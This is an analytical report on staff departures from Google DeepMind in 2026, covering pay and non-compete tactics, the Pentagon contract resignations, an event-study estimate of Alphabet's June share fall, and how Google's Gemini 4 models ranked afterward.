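Google was using special stock grants to keep researchers well before 2026. Victor's *Google's Defense Against OpenAI Talent Grab* reported that Google had given selected DeepMind researchers restricted stock worth up to millions of dollars each, from a special pool, while it was cutting jobs elsewhere. Restricted stock becomes the employee's property in stages, or vests, and people who leave early lose whatever has not vested. According to Ben's Bites' *Google takes on OpenAI's high pay offers for AI talent*, these grants vested unusually fast and went to people working on Gemini. Kahn reports that Google later also used accelerated vesting to counter Meta's offers.

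Faster vesting makes an offer more attractive, but the incentive to stay ends sooner. In another invented example, someone with a $4 million grant that vests evenly over four years gives up $2 million by leaving after two. If the grant vests over two years, the same person gives up nothing. Google then has to make another large grant or hope the person stays without one. Kahn thinks Shazeer and Jumper, who left anyway, had probably received fast-vesting stock.

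One engineer also told Nolan about large retention and equity bonuses for some staff, but employees said these had not made up for burnout.

In Britain, Google can also delay a researcher's next job with a non-compete clause, paying them to stay at home on what is known as garden leave. TechSpot's *Google's DeepMind accused of paying AI staff to do nothing* reports that people working on Gemini often had six-month clauses, while senior researchers could have year-long ones. English courts enforce such a clause if it is a reasonable way to protect the employer's legitimate interests. California bans non-competes, so Google can't use them there.

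A researcher's knowledge can go out of date during a year-long noncompete. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* reproduces a former employee's comment about a year's wait: "That's forever in AI." The employee also doubted that anyone would want to hire a person who couldn't start for a year. The noncompete clauses drew wide attention in 2025 when Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director, criticised them publicly.

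Non-competes probably became a stronger deterrent as the listings approached. A researcher in London who resigned in June 2026 under a year-long clause could not start at Anthropic until June 2027, and might miss the pre-IPO shares. But candidates also know about the clauses, which give a young researcher a reason to choose a lab without them over Google DeepMind. Counts of departures would not include researchers lost this way.

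Google's TPU chips give people a better reason to stay. Pichai listed "world-class compute" among the company's strengths in his August message, as Axios reports, and Albergotti had already described the TPUs as a recruiting advantage. They are a strong reason not to leave for a university or a small start-up. Yi Tay, for example, struggled with unreliable chips at Reka. But OpenAI and Anthropic also have huge amounts of computing power, so TPUs are less likely to stop somebody from joining either company.

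### Trailing in coding and working 60-hour weeks

"We're behind," one employee told Axios. All the current and former employees in Nolan's article of 10 August said having to catch up for the second time in less than five years had hurt morale. One of the engineers who faulted Google for starting late on AI coding said months have passed by the time a lab notices such a mistake, and fixing it "becomes political".

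Google accepts that it needed to improve in coding, but it disputes Axios' claim that poor morale was causing the shortfalls in its models. A handful of interviews can't show whether the poor morale or the shortfalls came first. Late models discourage the people building them, who may then work more slowly or leave, delaying the next model.

Frustration at being behind explains the summer 2026 exits better than it explains the decline that Zeki traced back to 2023. Gemini 3 beat its rivals as recently as late 2025. If Google catches up in coding, this reason to leave will largely disappear.

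A better model would do less to reduce bureaucracy. Current and former employees routinely described Google DeepMind to Kahn as bureaucratic, sometimes almost sclerotic, and very averse to risk. Shazeer is thought to have made the same complaint in his memo before he left the first time. Alphabet's defenders answer that a company with billions of users and large profits can't gamble like a start-up that loses money. That is a reasonable argument to make to shareholders, but it is unlikely to persuade a researcher who wants to try something risky to stay.

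The pressure to catch up also meant long hours. One engineer had worked 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time" and told Nolan that people burn out if the crunch never ends. Google answered that competition in AI was intense and cited researchers who had said publicly how excited they were about their work, though people can be excited about a project and still be exhausted by it.

Long hours are a poor explanation for moves to OpenAI or Anthropic, because there is no sign that people there work less. It is more likely that long hours make other reasons for leaving feel worse, since sixty hours a week is easier to put up with at a lab that is ahead, or when the employee's shares might be worth five times as much in a few years.

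### The turn from open-ended science to Gemini

Many long-serving employees chose DeepMind because they wanted to do science. "Anyone who joined before 2023 thought they were joining an AI research lab," a former engineer told Nolan. Google then asked them to build products. Tom Hurd of Zeki said that more research-minded staff had begun to look elsewhere, often starting companies and taking friends with them. David Silver fits this pattern, as his company has its own scientific goal.

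Outside scientists were not alarmed when DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. A DeepMind spokesperson told Scientific American that many of the reassignments had happened more than a year earlier (*DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team. Here’s why scientists aren’t alarmed*). John Moult, who co-founded the competition in which AlphaFold proved successful, was not surprised by the decision because the team had solved the problem it set out to solve. Debora Marks, a computational biologist at Harvard, said she would have done exactly the same.

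Moult also said that many related problems remained unsolved, including how proteins change shape and how other molecules bind to them. Jumper had been working on binding, so the work that interested him was far from finished when DeepMind moved most of his former colleagues to other projects. This may help explain his move to a company with new plans in biology, though he has not given it as his reason.

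The wish to get away from commercial products explains the departures of Jonas Adler and Alexander Pritzel less well. Google had moved both from protein research to Gemini, and they then left for Anthropic, whose main business is a competing language model.

Google DeepMind had also made it harder to publish. According to Nolan, the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. It became harder to get approval for papers that might expose weaknesses in Google's products or give away commercially valuable techniques. DeepMind said that it remained committed to publishing and was updating its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to the field. Hurd observed that the lab's hiring record worsened over the same period, but so many other things changed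 in those years that the timing is weak evidence of a connection.

One researcher who signed his name offers better evidence. Nicholas Carlini studies how attackers can fool AI models or make them misbehave. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote in March that he was leaving after seven years because getting papers approved had become considerably harder. He said he had published as much as he did only by forcing his way through "regardless of what the rules say". He blamed DeepMind's leadership but praised his colleagues and immediate managers.

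Carlini understood that Anthropic would keep its model-training methods secret but publish work on safety and security, because everyone needs to be safe. He spent more than twenty hours talking to people there before he accepted, and he committed to only a year. He admitted that he might have received assurances that others would not get.

His account is convincing about security researchers, whose papers often reveal flaws in their employer's products. It is less relevant to people who design language models, because Anthropic and OpenAI keep that work secret too. A designer who left Google DeepMind over publication rules would do better to go to a university. Carlini's letter also partly supports Hassabis's view of Google DeepMind's researchers. Although he was leaving for a competitor, Carlini wrote that Google had "some of the most talented people in the world".

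### The pull from London to California

Engineers told Nolan about a "background pressure" of things moving from London to Mountain View, Google's headquarters in California. One said reporting lines had been shifting away from Hassabis for a while. When Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works in Mountain View, began running the lab day to day in August without the title of chief executive, some employees saw it as a further loss of independence.

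A Google spokesperson disputed that power was moving, saying that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London and that the lab would keep its research autonomy. Nolan published these interviews five days after the change, when staff had much to worry about but had seen almost none of its effects.

None of the well-known people who left has publicly given the move to California as a reason. The only public link between this complaint and Jumper, Adler and Pritzel is that all three had worked in London. The issue may matter more to current staff who don't want to move 6,000 miles for a say in what the lab does. Google would also be less able to stop anyone who did move from joining a competitor, because California does not enforce non-competes.

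Some employees had complained about Hassabis's absence even before he changed jobs. One engineer had never seen him walk around the part of the office where people worked on Gemini, whereas Sergey Brin was "incredibly hands-on". Alex Turner, a former research scientist, told Axios that Hassabis lacked the consistent internal presence that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei seemed to have at their companies. Google responded that Hassabis was often in the London office, regularly visited Mountain View and covered both time zones.

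### The Pentagon contract

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. 王 reports that the agreement includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight and control. Critics consider this too weak. According to Fortune (2026), Turner wrote that Google had no right to veto a use and had agreed to modify its safety filters at the government's request. OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and others accepted similar terms. Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk.

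Google told Business Insider that the deal amended an existing contract, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Around 600 employees across the company, including more than 20 directors and vice presidents, had signed a letter urging Pichai to reject all classified work. Some accounts present the letter as a response to the deal, but Turner, who signed it, says it came just before news of the deal broke.

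Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026), he describes campaigning against the deal for several months. He wrote a 25-page proposal with contract terms and a review body to oversee them, and sent it to Hassabis. Hassabis referred it to senior policy staff, who never gave Turner their assessment. Turner also collected about 250 signatures on a petition asking Jeff Dean to intervene, and made his case to Dean over lunch.

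Turner's strategy depended on his belief that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers resigned, because a few hard-to-replace people drive the important teams. He thought Dean alone could stop the contract by threatening to leave. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in its court case against the Pentagon, but Google signed its own deal anyway. If Turner read Google's executives correctly, they privately worry about losing stars far more than the spokesperson's remark about "a handful of exits" implied.

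Turner writes in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* that he left on 9 June, two weeks before Hassabis spoke at Cannes. He had begun to think about leaving in February, partly because he thought he might do better safety work elsewhere, and believes he would have stayed a few more months without the Pentagon deal. He declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed when he published his account, so Google had not lost him to a competitor.

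It is hard to tell how many others left for this reason. In July, Turner knew of only one, René Mayrhofer, who directed Android platform security, outside Google DeepMind. He wrote in his resignation letter that Google's management had "lost its moral compass", according to TechRadar's *‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'*. Anonymous employees told Axios that the contract often came up in exit interviews. Google denied that people were leaving in large numbers because of it. Both accounts could be true, because someone who has already accepted a job at Anthropic may well mention the contract in an exit interview.

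More resignations followed in October. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist, had called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words" in the spring but stayed for about six months. He told the BBC that Google's governance was too weak for it to safely deploy AI in military settings or, later, develop superintelligence. Other employees who talked to the BBC were still leaving, according to Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). A July count therefore could not include everyone who left over the contract.

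Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori joined in 2023 to work on AI for electricity grids and also became troubled by Project Nimbus, Google's cloud contract with Israel. The day after Google announced the classified Pentagon deal, she stopped working, using sick leave and holiday. In her resignation letter she wrote that she no longer expected the technology to benefit society, so she is unlikely to be happier at OpenAI or Anthropic.

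Google told the BBC in general terms that it reviews public-sector contracts through a consistent process that includes its AI principles. The critics respond that Google weakened those principles in February 2025 by removing its commitments not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google had made those commitments in 2018 after protests over Project Maven, an earlier defence contract.

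The change to the principles also started the union campaign. In May 2026 a group of London employees asked Google to recognise a union, the first formal attempt of this kind at a frontier lab, according to Nolan. Google declined to do so voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's conciliation service. The two sides soon disagreed about which staff the union should represent. A spokesperson said the process was at an early stage and Google would negotiate in good faith. The campaign is a sign of discontent, but people who form a union usually mean to stay and bargain. They may change their minds if the campaign fails.

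The Pentagon contract seems to have caused a few departures and a good deal of unhappiness. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis*, Nolan's summary of the interviews three days later, listed poaching, frustration over coding and the pursuit of pre-IPO equity as reasons for the exodus, but not the contract. Anthropic is the obvious destination for a researcher who objects to the contract but still wants to build frontier models, yet none of the prominent researchers who went there in June has cited the contract as a reason.

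### Why people stay or join

Some employees with ethical objections stay because they hope to influence the company. Turner quotes Hassabis giving his biographer a version of this argument, that he wanted to be "at the table" when a safety issue came up so he could help decide it. Turner thinks the Pentagon contract disproves the argument, because the objectors won no binding concessions. But an employee can accept that they lost this time and still think the next decision would be worse without them.

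People who join mostly talk about the work and their colleagues. Carlini described Google Brain in 2018 as a dream job and by far the best place for open research. Liguori had thought of DeepMind as a "dream company" where she could work close to both scientists and programmers. Yi Tay returned because he wanted to be a scientist again, and Samira Khan valued the density of talent. These attractions still exist, although several people who left said the freedom to do open research had declined.

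Google also continued to attract people in groups. Bloomberg's *Google Hires Staff From AI Startup Contextual In Licensing Deal* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind agreed in May 2026 to hire more than 20 researchers from the start-up Contextual AI, including its chief executive, Douwe Kiela. Google was to pay roughly $100 million for the hires and a license to the technology, which is less than $5 million per researcher even if the technology was worth nothing. None of the recruits explained their choice in the report, and researchers hired this way may be following their chief executive as much as choosing Google.

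Google's best evidence that people want to work there comes from two figures it gave Axios in July. More than 90% of the people it offered AI jobs accepted, and a smaller share of its AI staff left in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The acceptance rate is slightly higher than the 88% that SignalFire reported for technical jobs at Anthropic in 2025, but it covers AI jobs throughout Google, and the rate for Google DeepMind alone might be higher or lower. Neither company's rate includes people who weren't interested enough to apply.

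The attrition claim is the more surprising one. If it is true of Google DeepMind, slower hiring mostly explains the lab's falling ratio of hires to departures in early 2026. But Google published neither the rate nor its definition of AI staff, and it may still count people on garden leave as employees. The claim also covers only the first half of the year, so it excludes the departures of Dean and his three colleagues in August. Even a complete and accurate figure would reveal little about the few most sought-after researchers.

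## How investors reacted to the departures

Alphabet's shares had their worst day in more than a year on Monday 22 June 2026, the day before Hassabis made his claim about talent. It was the first trading day since John Jumper announced his move to Anthropic, because American markets had closed the previous Friday for a public holiday. Fortune wrote that news of Jumper's and Noam Shazeer's departures had sent the shares down more than 5%, and many other outlets gave the same explanation.

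Alphabet has two classes of listed shares, A and C, which move almost together. The C shares closed at $348.78, down 5.08%, according to Briefing.com's *Stock Market Update* (2026). Parameter, a financial news site, gives $349.56 for the A shares, also down about 5%. Quartz reported that the loss had reached 7% earlier in the day.

Estimates of the market value lost run from $225 billion to almost $300 billion, mainly because some journalists wrote before trading ended. Parameter cites Dow Jones Market Data for a loss of $225 billion at the close, and an earlier Parameter article cites the same source for about $299 billion at the day's low. The two figures are consistent because both imply that Alphabet was worth about $4.43 trillion beforehand: 5.08% of that is $225 billion, and 6.75% is $299 billion. The Motley Fool's figure of roughly $250 billion, which Herald Business repeats, would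 match a fall of 5.6%, so it probably also comes from a price during the day.

The closing figure is the best one to use because it can be compared with other days. It was the largest one-day loss of value in Alphabet's history up to that point, though partly because the company had become so large.

### Separating the departures from the day's other news

Economists use a method called an event study to estimate how much of a price change one piece of news caused. They first look at a period before the news to see how the share usually moves with the market. They then use that relationship to predict the share's return on the day itself, and subtract the prediction from what happened. The remainder is the abnormal return:

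abnormal return = actual return − (α + β × market return)

Here β is the percentage the share usually moves when the market moves 1%, and α is its average daily drift, which is close to zero. On 22 June the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, fell 27.79 points to 7,472.79, or 0.37%. If Alphabet's β was 1, the predicted fall was 0.37% and the abnormal return was −5.08% + 0.37% = −4.71%. With a β of 1.5, the abnormal return would still be about −4.5%, because the market hardly moved.

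This makes about $209 billion of the $225 billion look specific to Alphabet. But the S&P 500 is a poor comparison for that day, because investors were selling the biggest technology companies and buying others. Seven of the index's eleven sectors rose, and so did the Russell 2000, an index of smaller companies. Amazon fell 4.75%, Microsoft 3.18% and Meta 2.32%. In Reuters' *S&P 500, Nasdaq close lower, dragged by Alphabet and megacap tech* (2026), an investment director at US Bank said, "The group tends to trade together."

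The table repeats the calculation with three benchmarks, assuming each time that Alphabet normally moves one for one with the benchmark.

| Benchmark | Change on 22 June | Alphabet's abnormal return | Equivalent loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −0.4% | −4.7% | $209 billion |
| Nasdaq Composite, an index with more technology companies | −1.3% | −3.8% | $166 billion |
| Average of Amazon, Microsoft and Meta | −3.4% | −1.7% | $74 billion |

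The last row is probably the most accurate, because those three companies were also spending heavily on AI data centres. Amazon's shares fell almost as much as Alphabet's, although Amazon had not lost a Nobel laureate and, as a large investor in Anthropic, should if anything have benefited from Jumper's move. Still, an average of three companies is a rough benchmark, and Amazon may have had other problems. Adding the chipmaker Nvidia, which fell only 1%, to the average raises Alphabet's abnormal loss to about $101 billion.

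Several pieces of news could have hurt all these companies at once. Reuters reported that more investors were questioning how much the largest data-centre builders were spending. Alphabet had raised $141 billion in debt and equity since October, according to Quartz. Bond yields were also rising because traders expected the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates. High yields tend to hurt the most expensive shares, as the Associated Press explained in *US stocks drift after oil prices ease and Big Tech stocks fall* (2026), published by WDBO.

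The Wall Street Journal had also published an interview with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, on the Sunday. He wanted AI to become a commodity instead of an expensive technology, according to Business Today's *Microsoft’s Satya Nadella calls for an AI reset* (2026). Microsoft planned to offer customers cheaper models and more control, as The Next Web's *Microsoft’s Nadella turns on the AI giants he helped build* reports. If models become interchangeable, Google and other companies that sell them will have to cut their prices.

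However, Nadella's argument partly conflicts with the idea that investors were alarmed about talent, because it matters less which lab has Shazeer if every lab's model is about as good as the others. An investor who was unsure how the market would develop could worry about both lost talent and similarly good models, but these are different reasons to sell.

### Alphabet's stake in SpaceX

Alphabet also owns shares in SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company, which had gone public ten days earlier. Some accounts of the June fall, such as Rallies, mention a 10% drop in SpaceX and an Alphabet stake of nearly 5%. Bloomberg Law's *SpaceX Declines for a Third Day After Announcing Bond Sale* (2026) shows that the 10% drop was only the morning's low. SpaceX closed down $30.40, or 16.4%, at $154.60.

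Tolomia (2026), writing for Quartz, puts Alphabet's stake in SpaceX at roughly 6%, but other reported figures imply about 4.2%. *SpaceX IPO rocket plunges $400B* (InvestmentNews, 2026) reports that SpaceX lost more than $400 billion in value that day. At a loss of $30.40 a share, that implies about 13.2 billion shares in total. Alphabet held 551.2 million of them at the end of June, according to a Reuters analysis published by CTV News.

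Whichever percentage is right, Alphabet lost about $16.8 billion (551.2 million × $30.40) if it held the same number of shares on 22 June. This is 7% of the $225 billion, or a little under 0.4 percentage points of the 5.08% fall. Investors may have lowered Alphabet's share price by less than that in response, because Alphabet was barred from selling the stake and would owe tax on any profit.

Subtracting the full $16.8 billion from Alphabet's abnormal losses, as calculated with the other technology companies, leaves about $57 billion, or $84 billion with Nvidia included. So the departures may explain between a quarter and just over a third of Alphabet's fall. The S&P 500 calculation would leave more than $190 billion, but attributing that much to the departures would mean treating Amazon's, Microsoft's and Meta's losses as a coincidence.

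Even the lower estimate, an abnormal return of −1.7%, could be mostly noise. If Alphabet's shares commonly move 1.5% more or less than those of similar companies in a day for no obvious reason, a return of that size would be unremarkable, though one of −4.7% would be rare.

The timing also makes it hard to attribute the whole fall to the two men. Shazeer's move had probably been public throughout Thursday's trading, so only Jumper's was new on Monday. Jumper was more famous, but Shazeer had co-led Gemini, the product that matters more to Alphabet's profits. Perhaps investors dismissed the first departure as bad luck but saw a pattern after the second. An event study of both departures would have to include Thursday as well as Monday.

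### What analysts thought the exits meant

Quartz reports that Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment bank D.A. Davidson, said the exits were raising concern that Google was "losing the war for talent at the frontier of AI". According to NeoFeed, a Brazilian business site, he said Google had gained a reputation as a winner partly because it had the most advanced model for a few weeks in 2025. He said its performance had since declined and the exits might be a sign that the company was falling behind. Dan Ives of Wedbush Securities called Jumper's departure a big loss and said there was "no way to sugarcoat it".

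The Motley Fool, an investment website, thought the reaction may have been excessive, according to Herald Business. It said that two people leaving could hardly justify such a loss, and that higher pay was a plausible reason for their move. The first point is right if the loss is supposed to measure the value of their work. Google's whole deal with Character.AI, which brought Shazeer back, cost $2.7 billion, so even $57 billion is far too much for two researchers.

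But Luria was treating the exits as a signal. Jumper and Shazeer knew things about Google's unreleased models that investors did not, and both chose to leave. Such a signal can change the value of a $4.4 trillion company by far more than anyone's work is worth. Suppose investors think Alphabet would be worth 20% less if it fell permanently behind in AI. The share price would then fall 1.7% if they raised their estimate of that risk by only 8.5 percentage points, say from 20% to 28.5%. A 4.7% fall would require a rise of more than 23 points, which seems a lot to infer from two departures.

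The investment research firm Morningstar kept its estimate of Alphabet's fair value at $433 a share and called the fall a buying opportunity. The A shares closed 19% below that estimate. Morningstar's *Alphabet* argues that the company's advantages would outlast the two departures because it owns every part of its AI business, from energy and chips to models and popular apps. It also argues that Anthropic has to make sales now, while Alphabet can sell computing power to Anthropic, keep Gemini competitive mostly for the sake of its advertising business, and work on longer-term bets such as robotics and fusion.

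Morningstar was mainly assessing whether the shares were cheap, rather than whether Hassabis was right, and it didn't dispute what Luria said about researchers. It even lists the partnership with Anthropic as a way for Alphabet to reduce its dependence on Gemini, so part of its case for the shares would hold even if Google lost the contest for talent.

### The larger fall in July and the reorganisation in August

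Alphabet's June record lasted only until 23 July, when the shares fell 7.1% and the company lost $294 billion in market value, according to Benzinga's *Alphabet Lost $294 Billion in One Brutal Day*. Alphabet had just reported record quarterly revenue, up 24% on the year before, and an 82% rise in cloud revenue. Another increase in planned spending on chips, servers and data centres seems to have upset investors, as Peers reported in *Wall Street Sends Google a Message* for The Information. The whole market fell that day because of the war with Iran, but Alphabet was among the worst hit.

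The July fall happened without a famous researcher leaving, which makes it more believable that worry about spending caused much of the June fall.

Alphabet's shares fell about 4% on 5 August, when Hassabis gave up the chief executive post and Jeff Dean and other senior researchers left, according to Cai's *Google shakes up AI leadership as DeepMind chief shifts role* (Reuters) and Albergotti's *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year* (2026). One headline gives 5% instead (*Alphabet shares fall 5% as AI pioneer Jeff Dean exits*). The S&P 500 fell 0.2% that day and the Nasdaq Composite 0.8%, according to La Nación's *How major US stock indexes fared Wednesday 8/5/2026* (2026). If Alphabet's fall was 4% and we again assume a β of 1, the abnormal return was about −3.8% against the S&P 500 and −3.2% against the Nasdaq.

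Both figures are slightly smaller than their June counterparts, even though Google lost more of Gemini's leaders in August. Investors may have expected further exits by then, or been reassured that Google named Hassabis's successor the same day and would own part of Dean's new company. The June figures may also include too much of that day's other news. There was other news in August too, as SpaceX's shares sank again after the company increased its own AI spending.

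The August announcement combined a change of chief executive with several resignations, and Google's flagship model was already late. Nobody can tell from one price how investors would have reacted to any of these alone. An executive told Albergotti that people at Google expected the change to speed up AI development. Some investors may have agreed, while others may have sold because of Dean.

### Alphabet's shares by early December

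If investors had simply panicked in June, the shares should have recovered quickly relative to the market, but they fell further that week, with the A shares reaching $337.39 on Friday 26 June. The following Monday they rose 4.8% to $353.65 as investors returned to large technology companies generally, according to Briefing.com's update for that day. They were then slightly above their 22 June close but well below the roughly $368 at which they had traded before that day. In mid-September they were at about $349, almost exactly where the June fall had left them (Bannon, 2026, *Alphabet (NASDAQ:GOOGL) Shares Up 3.2%*).

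The shares fell much further in the autumn. They dropped sharply in October, recovered to around $300, and then fell to a low of $238.05 in November, according to *Alphabet Aktie* (2026) and *Alphabet-Aktie +15%* (2026), two articles on the German site FinanzNachrichten. On 30 November they rose about 7% from a previous close near $275, which would put them at roughly $294, 20% below their level before the June fall. The S&P 500 was near 7,350 the same day, according to Reuters' *Wall Street climbs; Alphabet and other AI stocks rebound* (2026), only 2% below its level before the June fall.

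Alphabet had therefore done about 18 percentage points worse than the index in a little over five months. The departures of Jumper and Shazeer can explain very little of this gap, since most of it appeared in October and November, when investors were selling AI companies generally. Anthropic, which had hired Jumper and two of his former colleagues, fell below its IPO price of $83. Anyone who followed Morningstar's advice at the close on 22 June had lost about 16% by the end of November, though a fair-value estimate is meant for a much longer period.

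The rise on 30 November came as Google was catching up in AI, according to *Google holt im KI-Wettlauf auf* (2026) on FinanzNachrichten. *谷歌-A盘前涨1.74% 连发“王炸”大模型* (2026), a Chinese market report from 金融界, mentions four new versions of Gemini in about 50 days. Two days later the C shares fell 2.7%, and *AKTIE IM FOKUS* (2026), from the news agency dpa-AFX, linked this to renewed concern about AI spending.

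### What a share price can measure

A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, and for Alphabet that depends on advertising, cloud computing, interest rates and the cost of data centres as well as on AI research. The 7% fall in its shares on 23 July and the 7% rise on 30 November did not reflect matching changes in the quality of its research staff. At most, the June fall is evidence that investors had become less confident in Google's future in AI, and they could be wrong.

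Investors also learn about departures from the headlines, so the share price reflects the press's bias towards famous names. It is not separate evidence that Google was losing more talent than it gained.

The share price can still affect who stays, because Google pays its researchers partly in stock. A grant worth $4 million just before the June fall would have been worth about $3.2 million at the end of November. Google would have to add about $800,000 to restore the grant's original value, when investors were already complaining about its spending.

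## Google's models and leadership after the claim

The models Google releases are a more direct test of Hassabis's claim of "absolute frontier work" than its share price, but the result depends on the date. Google briefly had the top-ranked general model in late 2025, was well behind when he spoke in June 2026, and briefly ranked first again that autumn.

### Gemini 3 and the missed dates for Gemini 3.5 Pro

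Gemini 3 Pro came out in November 2025 and outperformed its rivals. OpenAI declared a "code red", an internal emergency, as Google had done three years earlier after ChatGPT launched. Micah Hill-Smith, co-founder of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that Google's model had topped his firm's rankings "for a brief moment".

Anthropic and OpenAI soon overtook Google. Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, then no other large model for more than seven months. In April, Sergey Brin urged the lab to move faster at a meeting with hundreds of employees, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026), a Reuters report.

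In May, Google unveiled Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference and promised to ship it in June. The model missed that date and another in mid-July, and Google never released it. Pal (2026) reported in *Google’s next Gemini upgrade might not arrive as soon as expected* that the model had fallen short of Google's internal goals for coding.

Instead, Google released three smaller models on 21 July, including Gemini 3.6 Flash, and hinted at Gemini 4. Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) suggested that the hint might be the bigger news. Alexandr Wang, who runs AI at Meta, responded on X with "Gemini who?", according to Axios. Hill-Smith ranked Gemini 3.6 Flash behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese labs, which put Google sixth or seventh. Flash models are meant to be cheap and fast, so this ranking partly reflects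 Google's failure to finish a large model.

In August the research firm SemiAnalysis concluded that Google DeepMind was no longer a frontier lab and had no chance of regaining the lead, according to DeepTech's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* ("Why is Gemini suddenly good again?", 2026). Some Gemini researchers stuck the report on their desks as motivation.

### Gemini 4

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presented it as a model for coding, office work and cyber defence. At first only a small group of cybersecurity partners could use it, but Google opened it to developers and paying subscribers on 13 October. By 18 November, three more models had followed.

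| Date | Model | Independent ranking or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | First overall for a short time |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Often outside the top five by June |
| 21 July 2026 | Gemini 3.6 Flash | Behind models from five or six other labs |
| 30 September 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | Level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | First overall |
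| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | A cheaper model for everyday tasks |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Third overall |

The rankings from July onwards come from Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index combines tests of reasoning, knowledge, coding and office work. Argon scored 53, the same as GPT-6 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro had scored 30, and the best of Google's newer Flash models had scored 41. Artificial Analysis put Google back among the top three labs.

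On the day of the announcement, Bloomberg reported that some Google employees had found Argon's performance lacking in internal tests. Google told Bloomberg this was inaccurate, according to Mills (2026) in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4*. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products, told Mills that many staff already relied on Argon for their hardest coding and research problems. The employees' reported doubts were reasonable, because a lab can train a model to do well on familiar tests without making it much more useful.

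Later results made that explanation less likely. In late October, Artificial Analysis revised its index so that most of it used private data, which is harder to train for. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that Carbon came first the next day with a score of 59. Argon scored 50 on the revised index, so Carbon led it by nine points, not the six that the original scores suggest.

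Carbon lost first place within three weeks. By 17 November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was second. Neon came out the next day and took third place with a score of 61, one point above Carbon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026). In early December, Fable 5.2, Astra and Neon were still their labs' leading public models.

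Rankings like these change with nearly every release, so how long a lab stays far behind is more informative than its rank on a particular day. Google's best public models clearly trailed for at least the four months from June to September 2026, then came close to or matched the best models.

Outsiders could compare only the models on sale, and in June that comparison did not support Hassabis's claim of "absolute frontier work" in language models. Hassabis could reply that he meant unreleased work. Kavukcuoglu said in a podcast interview that before Argon, Google's internal models had been far ahead of its public ones, according to DeepTech. Some of the research behind Gemini 4 must also have been under way when Hassabis spoke. But rivals had unreleased models too, such as GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI scrapped in September because of security problems.

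### Coding, factual accuracy, video and science

Google's models improved most in coding. When Hassabis stepped down as chief executive in August, Albergotti put them about six months behind the frontier in that area. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests models on tasks they complete by typing commands into a computer, Argon scored 57%, compared with 4% for the earlier Gemini 3.1 Pro. Two Claude models and GPT-6 Astra still scored higher, at 59% to 64%.

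Artificial Analysis also tests models with their makers' coding tools. In October, Carbon scored 59 with Google's Antigravity, and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 62 with Claude Code. In November, Neon scored 59, and Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2 both scored 58. The October and November scores are not comparable, because Carbon and Opus 5.5 each scored four points lower in November. A one-point lead also means little. Still, Google had roughly caught up with Anthropic in less than four months. The November article does not compare Neon with GPT-6.2 Astra on coding.

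Google's own programmers seem to have benefited as well. Those who used Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more code written by AI agents and had to undo nearly a third fewer changes, according to Newsroom America's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026).

Google's clearest lead is on Artificial Analysis's measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. Carbon's rate was 11%, compared with 50% for both Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, and only Argon's was lower. Carbon also led on one test of scientific tasks and one of office automation. It was weaker at longer office projects, where models from xAI, Meta and the Chinese company Moonshot AI beat it.

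Hassabis had named video models as part of Google's frontier work. *Google introduces three Gemini 4 models in November AI update* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that in November Google released Omni 1.2 Flash, which makes 15-second videos at a 30% lower cost, and described Genie 4, a new version of its virtual-world generator. As EconoTimes describes them, neither announcement includes a ranking against other labs.

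The science teams also kept working after John Jumper left. Google DeepMind (2026) lists two September releases: a third version of its WeatherNext forecasting model and an atlas of the predicted effects of every possible one-letter change in human DNA. In November it added AlphaProof Code, a system for checking that complex software is correct. This is good evidence that Google could still work across many fields after the departures, though some of the work must have begun well before them.

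### The reorganisation of 5 August

Google published the messages that Sundar Pichai and Hassabis sent to staff on 5 August 2026. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu became senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, reporting to Pichai. He took over Gemini's development, frontier research, and the Gemini app and developer teams. Jeff Dean announced his departure the same day.

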